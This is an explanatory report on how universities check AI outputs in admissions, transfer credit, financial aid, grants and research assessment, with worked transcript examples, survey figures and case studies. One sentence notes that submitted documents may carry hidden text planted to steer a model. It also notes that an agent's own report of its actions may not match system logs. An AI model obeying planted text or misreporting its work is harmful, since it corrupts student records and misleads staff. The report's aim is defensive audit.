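# Checking the work of AI in university administration: accuracy, human review and audit

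## What AI does in university offices and what there is to check

University administrators admit students, keep their academic records, award financial aid, buy goods and services, hire staff and manage research grants. Much of this work consists of reading documents and copying their contents into databases, or writing new documents from what the databases hold. Offices now give part of it to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict which text comes next. Given a document and an instruction, a language model can extract facts, make comparisons, summarise or draft. It can also make errors in fluent, tidy prose without marking where they are.

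An output is anything an AI system passes to a person or another system, from a single grade to a finished letter. Checking AI in administration means checking its outputs, and how to check one depends on its type and where it appears in the work.

### One transcript, from scan to student record

Fortune (2025) reported that colleges stress they use AI in admissions mainly to review transcripts and cut out data entry, so a transcript makes a fair example. Suppose that Ana Silva, an invented student, has finished a year at a college on the quarter system. She has earned 45 quarter credits with a grade point average of 3.01, and she wants to transfer to a university on the semester system. Her old college sends a scanned image of her transcript as a PDF. The file can be wrong before any AI processes it. If the second page is missing, for example, the file lacks a term of courses that no later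 step will restore.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture into text. Its output is a string of characters, and its typical mistakes are tiny, such as a 5 for an S or a speck of dirt read as a minus sign. On the usual four-point scale a B counts 3.0 and a B− counts 2.7. One false minus sign in a 5-credit course therefore costs Ana 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 grade points, which over 45 credits pulls her average from 3.01 down to 2.98. If her programme requires a 3.0, the speck has made her ineligible. (Some newer systems skip OCR and have a model read the image directly. The same misreadings can still happen, only now there is no intermediate text to inspect.)

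A language model then sorts the text into a schema, a fixed list of fields with a rule for what each may hold. Each field holds one value in a record, here the course code, title, term, credits or grade. The output is a table with one row per course. The model's mistakes at this step tend to be about what the text means. It may record a W, the mark for a course Ana withdrew from, as a failure. It may count a repeated course twice, or supply a credit value that the page does not show because most courses of that sort carry it. The schema gives her little protection because software can use it to reject a grade of "Q" or a course worth 500 credits, but not a B where the page has an A, since B is a valid grade.

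Next the system links the transcript to one student number, usually by matching the name, date of birth and previous college. Two students may both be called Ana Silva, and a wrong match harms both of them. One loses credits she earned, and the other has a stranger's grades added to her file, where anyone who opens it can read them.

Converting credits and grades usually needs no AI. Ordinary software multiplies quarter credits by two thirds, so Ana's 45 become 30 semester credits, and looks up each course in an articulation table, a list that matches other colleges' courses to the university's own. Even correct rules can give wrong results if the input is wrong. If an earlier step failed to record that Ana's college runs on quarters, she gets 45 credits and may learn in her final year that she is 15 short, about a semester's work. The reverse mistake would cut a semester student's 30 credits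 to 20, and that student would pay to earn ten of them again. College staff named confusion between quarter and semester credits as one of their concerns in *AI-Supported Credit Mobility* (Kilgore and Boeding, 2025), a survey paper from AACRAO, the American association of registrars and admissions officers.

A language model may now write a short summary of an applicant's file for the person deciding on it. Higher Ed Dive reports that Syracuse University uses AI to do this. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If it gives an applicant's average but leaves out that her grades rose every term, she will seem weaker to the reader than her transcript shows.

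A person then decides whether to admit Ana and which credits to grant. That person may open the PDF or read only the summary and the converted table, where any earlier mistake looks like a fact. At some institutions, no person is involved at this step. Fifteen of the institutions that Kilgore and Boeding surveyed used AI on ordinary transfer credit. At three of them, the AI recommended course equivalents for staff to act on. At another three, it decided the equivalents itself, and two more reported both.

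Last, the decision goes into the student information system, the university's master database, where other offices rely on it. Registration software uses it to check prerequisites, and the degree audit uses it to keep track of which required courses a student has completed. AACRAO's *August 2026, Eye on Research* (2026) contrasts errors in these records with those in an AI-generated school planner in Louisville that labelled Kentucky "Venecky". Teachers could have pupils tear out the bad pages, but an error in a degree audit may affect a student for years, and the student will have made choices based on it before anyone notices.

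The process that AI replaces is itself imperfect. Nearly 60% of adults who tried to transfer credit lost some of it, according to AACRAO's *February 2026, Eye on Research* (2026), although students can lose credit because of policy as well as error.

### The kinds of output

In handling Ana's transcript, AI produced most of the kinds of output that university offices get from it. These outputs differ in what a checker can compare them with and in how much opportunity there is to catch a mistake before it hurts someone.

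Extracted data are values copied out of a document. The University of Idaho's *AI for Research Administration* project is building open-source tools for data extraction in research administration, the office work around grants, along with tools for checking compliance and supporting decisions. A match is a claim that two records concern the same person or thing. UC San Diego's *TritonAI Updates* describe a system for registrar work that compares incoming transcripts with student records and passes uncertain cases to staff. Extracted data and matches normally have a right answer, which a checker can look up in the original document.

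Drafts and summaries have no single right answer. The plainest example is the job description, written in human resources. In EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, 32% of respondents had used AI to write one in the previous six months. The admissions summary in Ana's file is another example. Someone checking a draft or summary has to ask whether each statement is true and then what is missing, which is harder to answer.

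A recommendation proposes a choice that a person can reject. In procurement, for example, UC San Diego has a system that compares a contract's wording with positions the university has approved and proposes changes to a qualified reviewer. A decision takes effect without anyone's agreement, as when some registrars' offices let AI determine course equivalents. If reviewers accept every suggestion about students unread, the AI is in practice making the decisions, even though the university still describes its output as recommendations.

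AI systems that take actions are called agents. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account or a database, that chooses a step, carries it out, checks the result and continues until it determines that the task is finished. In NASFAA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Aid Offices* (2026), a survey by the American association of aid administrators, financial aid offices reported using agents to contact students and urge them to complete the FAFSA, the federal aid application. Staff can delete a bad draft before anyone reads it, but an agent may send a bad message to thousands of students before staff can check it.

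Universities tend to answer worries about AI with the phrase "human in the loop". Kilgore and Boeding use it for a collaboration in which human expertise improves the performance and accuracy of the AI. In everyday use it means only that a person is involved somewhere, but where that person is involved affects which errors they can catch. The University of Pennsylvania told applicants that staff review AI results on transcripts and transfer credit before those results affect a file, as Higher Ed Dive reports. At UC San Diego, staff see the transcript matches that the system flags as uncertain, so a wrong match that was not flagged would reach a reviewer only at Pennsylvania. AACRAO suggests asking instead who reads the output before it becomes a record, who is responsible when it is wrong, how an error gets corrected once it has reached a learner, and what the correction costs.

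### Verification and validation

Verification and validation are separate jobs, though people often use the words interchangeably. Verification means checking whether a particular output is right, as when someone opens Ana's PDF and confirms that the grade in the chemistry row matches the one on the page. Validation means checking whether the system works well enough for the office's purposes on the transcripts the office actually receives.

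Verifying individual outputs and validating the system are separate checks, and passing one does not mean passing the other. If an office validates an extraction system on typed transcripts from American colleges and then uses it on handwritten records from abroad, the validation no longer applies, though a clerk can still verify any single output. A system can also extract every value correctly and still be wrong for its purpose, as when it records only final course grades but the nursing programme admits on laboratory grades. An office that only verifies may keep correcting the same mistake indefinitely. Validation can tell it roughly how often the system errs, but not whether the system made an error on a particular applicant's record.

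The word "verification" can mislead financial aid staff in the United States because it already has a legal meaning in their offices. The Department of Education requires colleges to compare certain information on a student's FAFSA with supporting documents, as Baylor University's *Verification* page explains. This process checks the applicant's information, whether a person or software entered it. Under guidance from Federal Student Aid, the department's aid office, a selected student who qualifies for both subsidized and unsubsidized aid cannot avoid verification by taking only the unsubsidized kind, and each college must have written procedures that cover deadlines and the consequences of missing them.

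### The controls that offices already had

That federal procedure and most of the ideas in this field are much older than language models. Clerks misread grades too, and administrative offices long ago settled on a few ways to catch mistakes and fraud. Using AI creates a different problem for each method.

Separation of duties means that no one person can carry a transaction from start to finish. The employee who adds a supplier to the payment system cannot also approve the supplier's invoice, and when an instructor submits a grade change, the registrar's office posts it. A false entry then gets through only if two people fail or collude. An AI agent with permission to both prepare and post a credit award removes this separation without anyone having decided to. The same happens when two employees, each with a proper role, paste their halves of the task into the same AI tool.

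The most demanding kind of check by a second person is double data entry, in which two clerks type the same form without seeing each other's version and software lists the differences. Most review of AI output is much weaker, because the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and only has to agree.

Reconciliation compares two separately kept records of the same thing and explains every difference, as a finance office does with its ledger and the bank's statement. AI affects this check the least, because it does not depend on who or what did the work. However, it catches only a narrow range of errors. If 400 transcripts arrived this week and 398 appear in the student system, reconciliation shows that two are missing, but not whether the grades in the other 398 are correct.

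In the University of Toronto's *AI Task Force Report & Recommendations* (2025), the working group on administration treats AI output as information that enters one step of an existing workflow. It expects many existing ways of assessing new technology to apply to AI, and recommends using human judgement to make, review and approve administrative decisions.

### How widely universities use it

Sector bodies have surveyed the use of AI repeatedly, and reported use ranges from nearly everyone to almost no one, mostly because the surveys asked different questions of different people. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, asked individuals about any use at work, as did the British education technology body Jisc in its *2024/25 UK higher education professional services staff digital experience insights survey findings*. AACRAO asked about use by institutions, first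 for transfer credit. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Academic Operations* (Kilgore, 2026) then covered work such as scheduling and curriculum management. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed admissions leaders for the College Board, which runs the SAT, in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUCAUSE | 1,960 higher education employees, mostly in the US | Sept–Oct 2025 | 94% for work in the past six months |
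| NASFAA | 1,233 financial aid staff at 834 institutions | published April 2026 | 54% for aid work in the past six months |
| Jisc | 3,471 professional services staff at 18 UK organisations | Oct 2024–June 2025 | 39% in their roles, up from 25% a year earlier |
| Kilgore | 167 US institutions | Sept 2025 | 11% in academic operations, another 11% introducing it |
| Kilgore and Boeding | 114 US institutions | 2025 | 15% for transfer credit |
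| Bloem and colleagues | 345 admissions respondents; 262–277 on AI | July 2025 | 33% chatbots, 5% sorting and processing applications, 1% scoring written materials |

University offices commonly use AI to draft text but rarely to make decisions. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 62% had used AI to draft emails and 61% to summarise documents or meetings, but only 6% to screen applications.

None of these samples was drawn at random from all universities. Kilgore and Boeding's survey had a response rate of 6%, and Boeding co-founded a company that works in the field. The 18 organisations in the Jisc survey make up 5% of British providers. Coursedog, a software vendor, sponsored the academic operations survey, and Zoom supported the EDUCAUSE one, though EDUCAUSE says Zoom had no editorial influence. People interested in AI are probably also more likely to answer questions about it, which would make its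 use look more common than it is. The age of the figures could have the opposite effect. The College Board's figures describe the 2024–25 admissions cycle, and Fortune reported that Virginia Tech introduced an AI essay reader the following autumn. The British trend will be hard to extend because Jisc closed its survey programme in 2026, according to its report *A decade of digital insights*.

A university's list of approved systems will also miss some AI use. Fifty-six percent of the EDUCAUSE respondents had used AI tools at work that their institution did not provide. One remarked that AI is now built into ordinary software, so staff cannot always tell when a suggestion comes from it. The University of Toronto group concluded that assuming AI is in use may be more sensible than treating each use as a new choice.

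Review has not kept pace with the use of AI, at least in financial aid. In NASFAA's survey, about 41% of respondents reported no formal or informal review process for AI-assisted work. Some of them may have had nothing to review, since close to half the sample had not used AI for aid work. But only 5% reported a written rule that requires a human to check such work.

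## What makes an output correct

A registrar who calls the entry for Ana Silva's chemistry course correct may mean that it matches the transcript, that it is factually true, that it follows the university's rules, or that it reflects sound academic judgement. An output can meet one of these standards and fail another, so "98% accurate" means little until we know which standard it refers to.

An output meets the source standard if it agrees with the document that the AI worked from. If the page shows a B and the table has a B, the output passes, even if Ana earned a different grade. It meets the truth standard if what it states is true, which here means that Ana took the course and her instructor gave her a B. It meets the rule standard if it follows from the facts and the version of the institution's rules that applies to the student. The judgement standard matters where the rules leave a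 choice, as when a professor must decide whether Ana's statistics course covers enough to replace the university's own. An output meets it if a competent person who knows the facts and the rules could defend it.

Suppose that Ana forged her transcript by changing a C in chemistry to an A. If the system copies the A correctly, the output meets the source standard but fails the truth standard. Better extraction software would not help. To catch the forgery, the university would have to get the transcript directly from her old college. If the model instead supplies a credit value that the page does not show, the value may happen to be true, but it fails the source standard because nothing in the file supports it.

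Now suppose that the transcript is genuine and shows a C− in statistics. Until last year the university gave credit for a C−, but this year it requires a C. Software that still applies the old rule will wrongly award credit, even though it read the grade correctly and Ana earned that grade. A decision can also follow the current rule and still be a poor judgement. If the rule accepts any statistics course with "comparable content", an evaluator could approve one that doesn't cover regression for a student whose second-year courses assume it.

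### Where the reference answer comes from

A checker scores an output by comparing it with a reference answer, which is the answer the office treats as correct. Each standard needs a reference answer from a different source, and each kind of reference answer can be wrong.

For the source standard, a person reads the page and records what it shows as the reference answer. People mistype, and they disagree about smudged text. They may also interpret a field differently, with one clerk entering the credits a student attempted and another the credits she earned. When the AI's output differs from the reference answer, someone should check the document again before counting the difference as the AI's error.

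For the truth standard, the reference answer has to come from outside the file, usually from whoever created the fact, such as the college that gave the grade or the agency that awarded the grant. Official records have gaps too. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) note that in the public grants database they used, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field for a project's lead researchers is often blank or names only a contact person. A checker who took that field as complete would mark a researcher's real role in a grant as false.

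For the rule standard, the reference answer comes from applying the written rule by hand or in a separate calculation. The usual danger is using an outdated version of the rule. British universities are preparing for the next Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of their research. REF 2029 (2025) first published its guidance in January 2025 and issued the final version in November 2026. Between those dates, REF 2029 added entries to its change log for the rules on research outputs, covering which outputs are eligible, what data universities must supply and how audits work. A list of eligible papers checked against the 2025 text may now be wrong, so a reference answer of this kind needs to include the date of the rule it used.

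Under the judgement standard, the reference answer can only come from people, and they may disagree. Texas A&M requires students to take a course on Texas government. In GovTech's *University-Developed AI Tool Helps Simplify Transfer Process*, an administrator there says that whether a course from another state counts may depend on what a professor thinks the class is for. A professor who wants students to know Texas institutions will refuse a course on Georgia's government, but one who wants them to understand how state governments work may accept it.

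For *Automating Transfer Credit Assessment in Student Mobility*, Chandrasekaran and Mago (2021) sent 14 computer science professors at a Canadian university the learning outcomes of seven pairs of courses, with the institutions' names removed, and asked whether each pair deserved credit. Five replied. The most lenient granted credit for six pairs and the strictest for one. The researchers used the majority vote as the reference answer, and their software matched it on six pairs. When they changed one setting to make the software more lenient, it matched the most lenient professor on six pairs, and when they made it stricter, it matched the strictest on six. The software thus scored 86% against each of three conflicting sets of answers. Seven pairs are far too few to establish how good the software is, but they show that its score depends on whose judgement the office adopts.

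Chandrasekaran and Mago ran their survey because they did not trust staff's past credit decisions as reference answers, although a university has thousands of these and can use them for free. Citing earlier research, they say that the reputation of the sending institution and administrative convenience have influenced many of those decisions. Suppose that staff once refused 40 courses from a little-known college that they would have accepted from a famous one. Scoring against those refusals would give 40 correct answers to a system that had learned to refuse that college and 40 errors to one that compared only the content of the courses.

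Scoring a tool against past staff decisions also cannot show that it is better than the staff. Every departure from those decisions counts as an error, so the best possible result is a match. CourseWise, which about 120 American campuses are piloting, learns from an institution's past credit decisions and suggests equivalents for staff to approve or deny. A partner in the project told GovTech that testing had brought its accuracy level with that of human mappings.

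### Transfer credit in New York

CourseWise grew out of research with the State University of New York (SUNY), a system of 64 institutions. The 52 that supplied complete data had 156,968 formal agreements, each counting a course at one campus as a particular course at another. In *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption*, Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos (2026) set out to find more. Pardos created CourseWise and runs the Berkeley laboratory behind it.

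Kwak and colleagues first asked people whether they would accept an AI's suggestions. Forty-one transfer staff in New York State each saw ten courses from Laney, a Californian community college. For each course, the software suggested seven possible equivalents at the University of California, Berkeley, and the respondent picked one or said that none would do. Nineteen SUNY faculty members did the same with eight courses each, choosing among courses at their own campus. Staff picked an equivalent in 63.25% of cases and faculty in 59.21%. The study's adoption rate, 61.23%, is the average of these two figures.

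The survey measured whether staff could find an acceptable suggestion on a short list, so the 61% is not the share of the AI's suggestions that were right. Staff saw seven suggestions at a time and could accept only one, which means they accepted about 9% of the suggestions they saw. They were also judging courses at two institutions outside their own state.

Respondents complained that the software matched words and ignored content. It had paired *Topics in Algebra* with *Elements of Algebra*, which may have little in common. The researchers then built a better model. Such software turns each course description into a list of numbers, and similar descriptions get similar numbers. The new method uses existing agreements to adjust each college's numbers so that courses faculty have declared equivalent are close together. This reduces the effect of local wording. Eleven internships from different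 departments at SUNY Cortland had clustered together because all their titles contained "Internship". After the adjustment, each moved towards its own subject.

The researchers tested the model by holding back a fifth of the agreements at a time, training it on the rest and counting how often its top suggestion matched the course in the held-back agreement. The new method was right 76.4% of the time and the best method from earlier research 13.9%, which is the 5.5-fold gain in accuracy that the paper reports. The gain is less than twofold over the model that staff and faculty had seen in the survey, which scored 41.3%.

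The reference answers in this test are past faculty decisions, which have the faults described above. If faculty once approved a poor match, the model must repeat it to score. If two courses would serve equally well, the model loses a point for choosing the one nobody listed.

The study projects a 12-fold rise in opportunities to transfer credit. The model found 2,787,526 further pairs of courses whose similarity exceeded a threshold. Multiplying these by the 61.23% adoption rate gives 1,706,802 pairs that staff and faculty might approve. Together with the existing agreements, the total would be 11.87 times the number SUNY has today.

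Nobody in the study reviewed any of the new pairs. The projection takes an adoption rate from people choosing among seven options and applies it to pairs that each offer only one. The threshold may also let through many pairs that are similar but not equivalent, because the researchers' examples of wrong answers were random pairs of lower-level courses without an agreement. Telling algebra from ceramics is much easier than telling two algebra courses apart. The researchers used random pairs because SUNY had no list of pairs that faculty had considered and refused.

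Kwak and colleagues consider the projection conservative because the new model is more accurate than the one in the survey. They have a point, since the new model's top suggestion is the known equivalent 76.4% of the time, while the old model's top five included it 71.3% of the time. However, those percentages cover only courses that have a known equivalent, and some courses in the new pairs may have none. The researchers also concede that respondents only stated an intention, and that reviewers might be stricter when a student's credits are at stake. Even if reviewers approved all 1.7 million pairs, the credits recovered would depend on how many students took those courses and transferred between those campuses.

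### An agent that drafts impact records in Chicago

Arvan and colleagues tested an agent on live administrative work at a University of Illinois Chicago centre that uses NIH money to support early-career medical researchers. The centre must document what became of the researchers' work. The agent searches research databases and the web for each researcher's positions, grants, media coverage and effects outside academia. It then assembles a file in which each finding should have a source, and writes a one-sentence summary of each impact.

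In July 2026 it produced 507 findings about ten researchers. Two staff members who normally do this reporting separately reviewed every finding, opening each source before accepting, editing or rejecting the finding. Both accepted or edited 414 findings (81.7%), both rejected 31, and they split on the other 62.

The reviewers therefore agreed on 445 findings, or 88%, which sounds high. But both of them kept nearly everything, and two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. As *Do they agree?* (2015) defines it, it compares the agreement that two raters reached with the agreement to expect by chance:

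kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 or less means agreement no better than chance. In Chicago, one reviewer kept 89.9% of the findings and the other kept 85.6%. If they had decided at random at those rates, both would have kept a finding 0.899 × 0.856 = 76.95% of the time and both would have rejected it 0.101 × 0.144 = 1.45% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 78.4%. They actually agreed 87.77% of the time, so kappa is (0.8777 − 0.7841) / (1 − 0.7841) = 0.43, which is moderate agreement by a common convention.

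Kappa falls quickly when one answer dominates, so 0.43 does not mean that the reviewers were careless. Of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only a third. Working alone, the more lenient reviewer would have let 42 findings into the record that the other rejected, and the stricter reviewer would have let in 20 that the lenient one rejected.

Arvan and colleagues gave each of the 93 findings a main cause. Most of the causes have to do with rules or judgement:

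| Main cause | Findings | Standard it mainly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source, such as a directory of doctors | 33 | Rule (which sources count) |
| Not a completed impact, or a claim stronger than its evidence | 22 | Judgement; source, if overstated |
| Researcher's role too small | 16 | Judgement |
| No source given | 8 | Rule |
| Wrong category | 8 | Rule |
| Broken or mismatched link | 4 | Source |
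| Irrelevant to the researcher's work | 2 | Judgement |

Many of the rejected findings were real activities or grants that a reviewer thought did not belong in the record, so the 81.7% does not mean that the agent gets 18% of its facts wrong. Arvan and colleagues describe the four bad links as the closest it came to inventing something. The rates for different parts of the file support this reading. Both reviewers kept 96.7% of the entries on career history, where a page either shows a job or does not, but only 64.9% of those on community impact, where someone has to decide whether providing medical care is an impact or just the researcher's job.

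The reviewers could only judge what the agent had proposed, and the study did not measure how much of the impact evidence the agent had missed. No one asked the ten researchers, who would know best, whether their files were accurate and complete. Arvan and colleagues plan to ask them in future work.

Each member of staff spent a median of 14 minutes reviewing a researcher's file. Staff estimated that assembling a file by hand would take 15 hours, but the study had no comparison group in which people built the same files without the agent. It therefore did not measure the time saved or show whether handmade files would have been better. Some saving is plausible, since another centre reports about nine hours for a single project's impact profile. However, the 14 minutes is one person's time, and the 81.7% figure comes from two reviewers.

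### Research quality in Britain

When universities score research quality, there may be no document that settles whether a score is correct, unlike in Chicago, where reviewers could open a source. REF panels grade each paper or book from one star to four, and the results influence how the government distributes about £2 billion a year, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*. Departments therefore grade their own papers beforehand to choose which to submit. The Bristol professor who led the report says that universities already use generative AI widely but quietly in their REF work.

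University policies restrict the use of AI in REF preparation. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* permits AI for modelling a submission and for editorial drafting but requires people to make every decision about research quality. LSE's *Use of AI in REF preparations* allows AI to collate data and write first drafts, which staff must verify, edit and approve.

Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, compared AI scores with a department's own ratings for 58 articles from the information school at the University of Sheffield. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had then agreed a rating, which the researchers translated into four levels. Versions of ChatGPT and Gemini scored every article 30 times in each test. ChatGPT's average scores tended to be higher for articles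 the department had rated higher, with a moderate correlation.

The correlation was about as strong when ChatGPT saw only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the articles' quality rather than evaluating it, since an abstract rarely contains enough to judge a study's rigour. In one case ChatGPT, working from the abstract, criticised an article for omitting details about its participants that were in the full text. An output can therefore match the reference answer for reasons that no reviewer would defend. Gemini, given the PDFs, hardly distinguished between articles and returned a 3 in 95% of its 1,740 attempts. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better.

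However good a model is, its scores can only be checked if there are reliable scores to compare them with. Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025), in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, wanted to compare ChatGPT's scores with the official REF scores for 822 business papers. The REF had destroyed the scores of individual papers, because they were personal data, and had published only the percentage of each university's work at each level. The researchers therefore used the percentages to work out where the boundaries between levels would have to lie on ChatGPT's scale. These boundaries can reproduce a university's totals even if individual papers are placed at the wrong level, because a paper scored too high cancels out one scored too low. A department choosing papers, however, needs the individual scores to be right. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate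 research environments?*, report that AI scores correlate positively with expert scores in some or all fields, but some of that evidence also relies on a proxy for the REF scores.

Even where individual scores are kept, they may be unreliable. Italy's national research agency grades some articles by peer review and others by citations and journal rankings, and it tested whether the two methods agree. Its report on the second test stated that they agreed with each other more than two peer reviewers did, which the agency took as support for using both. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, reanalysed the data and found that in the sciences, engineering and medicine the two methods agreed weakly at best on individual articles. If reviewers barely agree with each other, a method can match peer review better than that and still match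 it poorly.

Researchers now make the agency's argument with AI as the second method. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals and their scores correlated at 0.56, while the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The paper concludes that AI judges are a reasonable proxy for experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing pairs of research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time and with the AI judge 68% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. These results show that the AI judges disagreed with experts no more than another expert would, but the experts often disagreed with each other, so this is weak support for letting either an AI or a single expert decide alone.

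Experts sometimes agree more than this. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that they agreed 86% of the time on the overall usefulness of AI-written literature reviews. Two AI judges also agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect of quality, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. The paper attributes this to both judges' tendency to score polished prose highly. If an office uses a second AI to confirm the first one's work, agreement between them may reflect the same tendency.

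An office that wants to score an AI's judgements first has to measure how far its own staff agree. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) makes the same argument about journal reviewing, where reviewers agree only to a limited degree and knowing who wrote a paper can sway them. The office can have several people decide the same cases separately and count the AI as wrong only where they largely agree. Where they split, the case has no single right answer, and treating the majority vote as correct would hide that.

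### Which standard to apply

An office should score each standard separately, because an overall figure can hide a complete failure on one of them. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), AI models and people checked 17 rheumatology articles against a reporting checklist. Overall agreement was 85%. The models and the human reviewers agreed completely on standard formatting items, but one model and the senior reviewer agreed less than chance would predict on whether an article dealt properly with patients who dropped out.

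The kinds of output that university offices get from AI call for different standards:

| Output | Standard | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted value | Source | The page, read by someone who has not seen the AI's value |
| Match | Truth | Confirmation from the student or the other college that both records belong to one person |
| Converted grade or credit | Rule | A separate calculation under the rule that applies to this student |
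| Draft or summary | Source for each statement; judgement for what it omits | The full file, and people who know it |
| Recommendation | Rule, then judgement | Several qualified people who decide without seeing the AI's suggestion |
| Decision | All four | All of the above, plus proof that the documents are genuine |
| Action by an agent | Rule and truth | The agent's permissions, and the log of the system it acted on |

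The office should judge extraction software only by the source standard. If it counted Ana's forged A as an extraction error, it would spend money on better software and keep accepting forged transcripts. Checking that documents are genuine is a separate task, and someone has to be responsible for it.

A decision has to meet all four standards because it affects the student without anyone checking it first. Ana loses or gains the same credits whether the cause is a misread grade, a forged page, an old rule or a bad judgement about statistics. With an agent, the office also has to check whether the action took place. An agent's report that it has emailed 3,000 students is itself an output, which the office can check against the mail server's log.

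## How outputs go wrong

Some errors are obvious, such as an empty table or a letter that breaks off mid-sentence, and staff usually fix these before they do harm. A silent error is a wrong output that looks normal and raises no warning. Most kinds of error are silent at least some of the time, and what a checker must examine to find one depends on how it arose.

### Errors in data taken from documents

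OCR software compares the marks on a page with the shapes of known characters and picks the closest match. Misread digits are harder to notice than misread letters, because 3.1 and 3.7 are both possible grade point averages, while an error like "Chemistrv" is often visible as a non-word. A language model that then tidies the text may make a garbled passage readable and so remove the only sign that the scan was bad. Robison, in *Output we can trust*, a workshop for the University of Idaho's research administration project, warns that data from a scanned document can never be better than the OCR, and that OCR errors pass unnoticed into every later step. Errors usually occur in budget tables and in stamped or highlighted headers. If the software reads two columns of a grant budget as one, money for the second year may be recorded under the first.

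Omissions are hard to notice because nothing in the output shows that something is missing. A scan may lack a page, a search may miss the right document, or a model may leave an important condition out of a summary. One of Robison's exercises is to extract the requirements from a US National Science Foundation call for proposals, which Robison chose because its special requirements are easy to miss. Suppose such a call has 40 requirements and the model lists 38. An administrator who checks each listed item against the call will find that all 38 are correct, but the funder may still reject the application over one of the two missing requirements. To find those, she has to go through the call and check that each requirement is on the list.

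A schema can cause errors as well as prevent them. Some systems force the model's output to fit the schema exactly. If the schema requires an end date but the award notice gives only a start date, the model must still produce an end date. It will tend to produce a likely one, perhaps twelve months after the start, and the software will accept it. Robison therefore advises offices to count outputs that don't fit the schema separately from outputs with wrong values, and to record any field that the model filled or skipped without flagging it. If the schema allows "not stated" as an answer, the model doesn't have to invent a value, but it may then give that answer even when the value is on the page.

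Accurate data can also end up in the wrong student's record. Matching software scores how alike two records are, so it can confuse twins who share a surname, a birth date and a college. If an office scans a stack of transcripts into one file and the software misses where one student's pages end, the next student's grades also go into the wrong record. Each grade still matches the PDF, so comparing the grades won't reveal the error. The checker has to look at the name and student number on each page.

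Submitted documents can also contain text, sometimes invisible to a human reader, that someone has put there to influence the model.

### Errors in rules, advice and claims

Systems apply outdated rules partly because the old and new versions of a rule are worded almost alike. Many systems answer a question by searching the university's documents for similar passages and giving these to a language model. Last year's page on transfer deadlines matches Ana's question about as closely as this year's does, so the search may return either one, and if the page has no date, the model cannot tell whether it is current. A model that answers without searching relies on its training text, which may be older than the current rule. Systems also miss exceptions because the general rule appears in many more documents than an exception does, such as one for students with military service. The model is therefore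 more likely to repeat the general rule to a student it doesn't cover.

A third of the admissions offices in the College Board's survey used chatbots, which pass such errors straight to students. If a chatbot tells Ana that the deadline is 15 March when it is 1 March, she will miss it, and the admissions office will see only a late application. No staff member read the answer before she did, and she may not have kept a copy. An office can find these errors by regularly asking the chatbot common questions and comparing its answers with the current rules.

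Drafts often claim more than the evidence supports. Robison gives workshop participants a small table of invented figures for a research office. In one year, proposals fell from 11 to 6, awards rose from 1 to 9, and award money rose from $825,000 to $5.45 million. Awards follow proposals by a review cycle, so the two need not move together. A summary for university leaders can safely report that award money grew more than sixfold. One of Robison's sample sentences credits this growth to an increase in proposals, which the table contradicts. Another credits industry sponsors, which the table doesn't cover. Language models tend to add explanations like these because, in the reports they learned from, a sentence about growth often comes with a reason for it.

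Results can also change when the office keeps its rules the same. The supplier may replace the model, or a colleague may reword the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each case. Clear cases will usually get the same result as before, but borderline ones can get a different one. Robison gives the example of a system that sorts conflict-of-interest disclosures and cost transfers (which move spending from one account to another) into cases to clear, review or escalate. A small change to the prompt could send hundreds of cases to the wrong group before auditors notice.

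Suppose an office handles 2,000 cost transfers a year, and after an update the system escalates 4% of them instead of 10%. Staff will no longer see 120 cases a year that they would have seen before. Each of the 120 looks like any other cleared transfer, so the change shows only in the totals. Outputs can vary even without an update, because a language model picks at random among likely continuations and can answer the same question differently each time.

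### Errors that build up as a document is edited

Staff amend the same policies and ledgers for years. If they ask a language model to make each change, it may also alter other parts of the document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using DELEGATE-52, a test they developed at Microsoft Research.

Scoring an edit normally requires someone to write a correct version to compare it with. The researchers avoided this by choosing edits that can be undone. In one, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. The result should match the original, so any difference in content is an error. The researchers call such a pair of edits a round trip. They ran ten in a row, each starting from the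 result of the last, for a total of 20 edits.

Researchers tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes and computer code. For each domain, they wrote software that breaks a document into its parts and scores how much of the original remains. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

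| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

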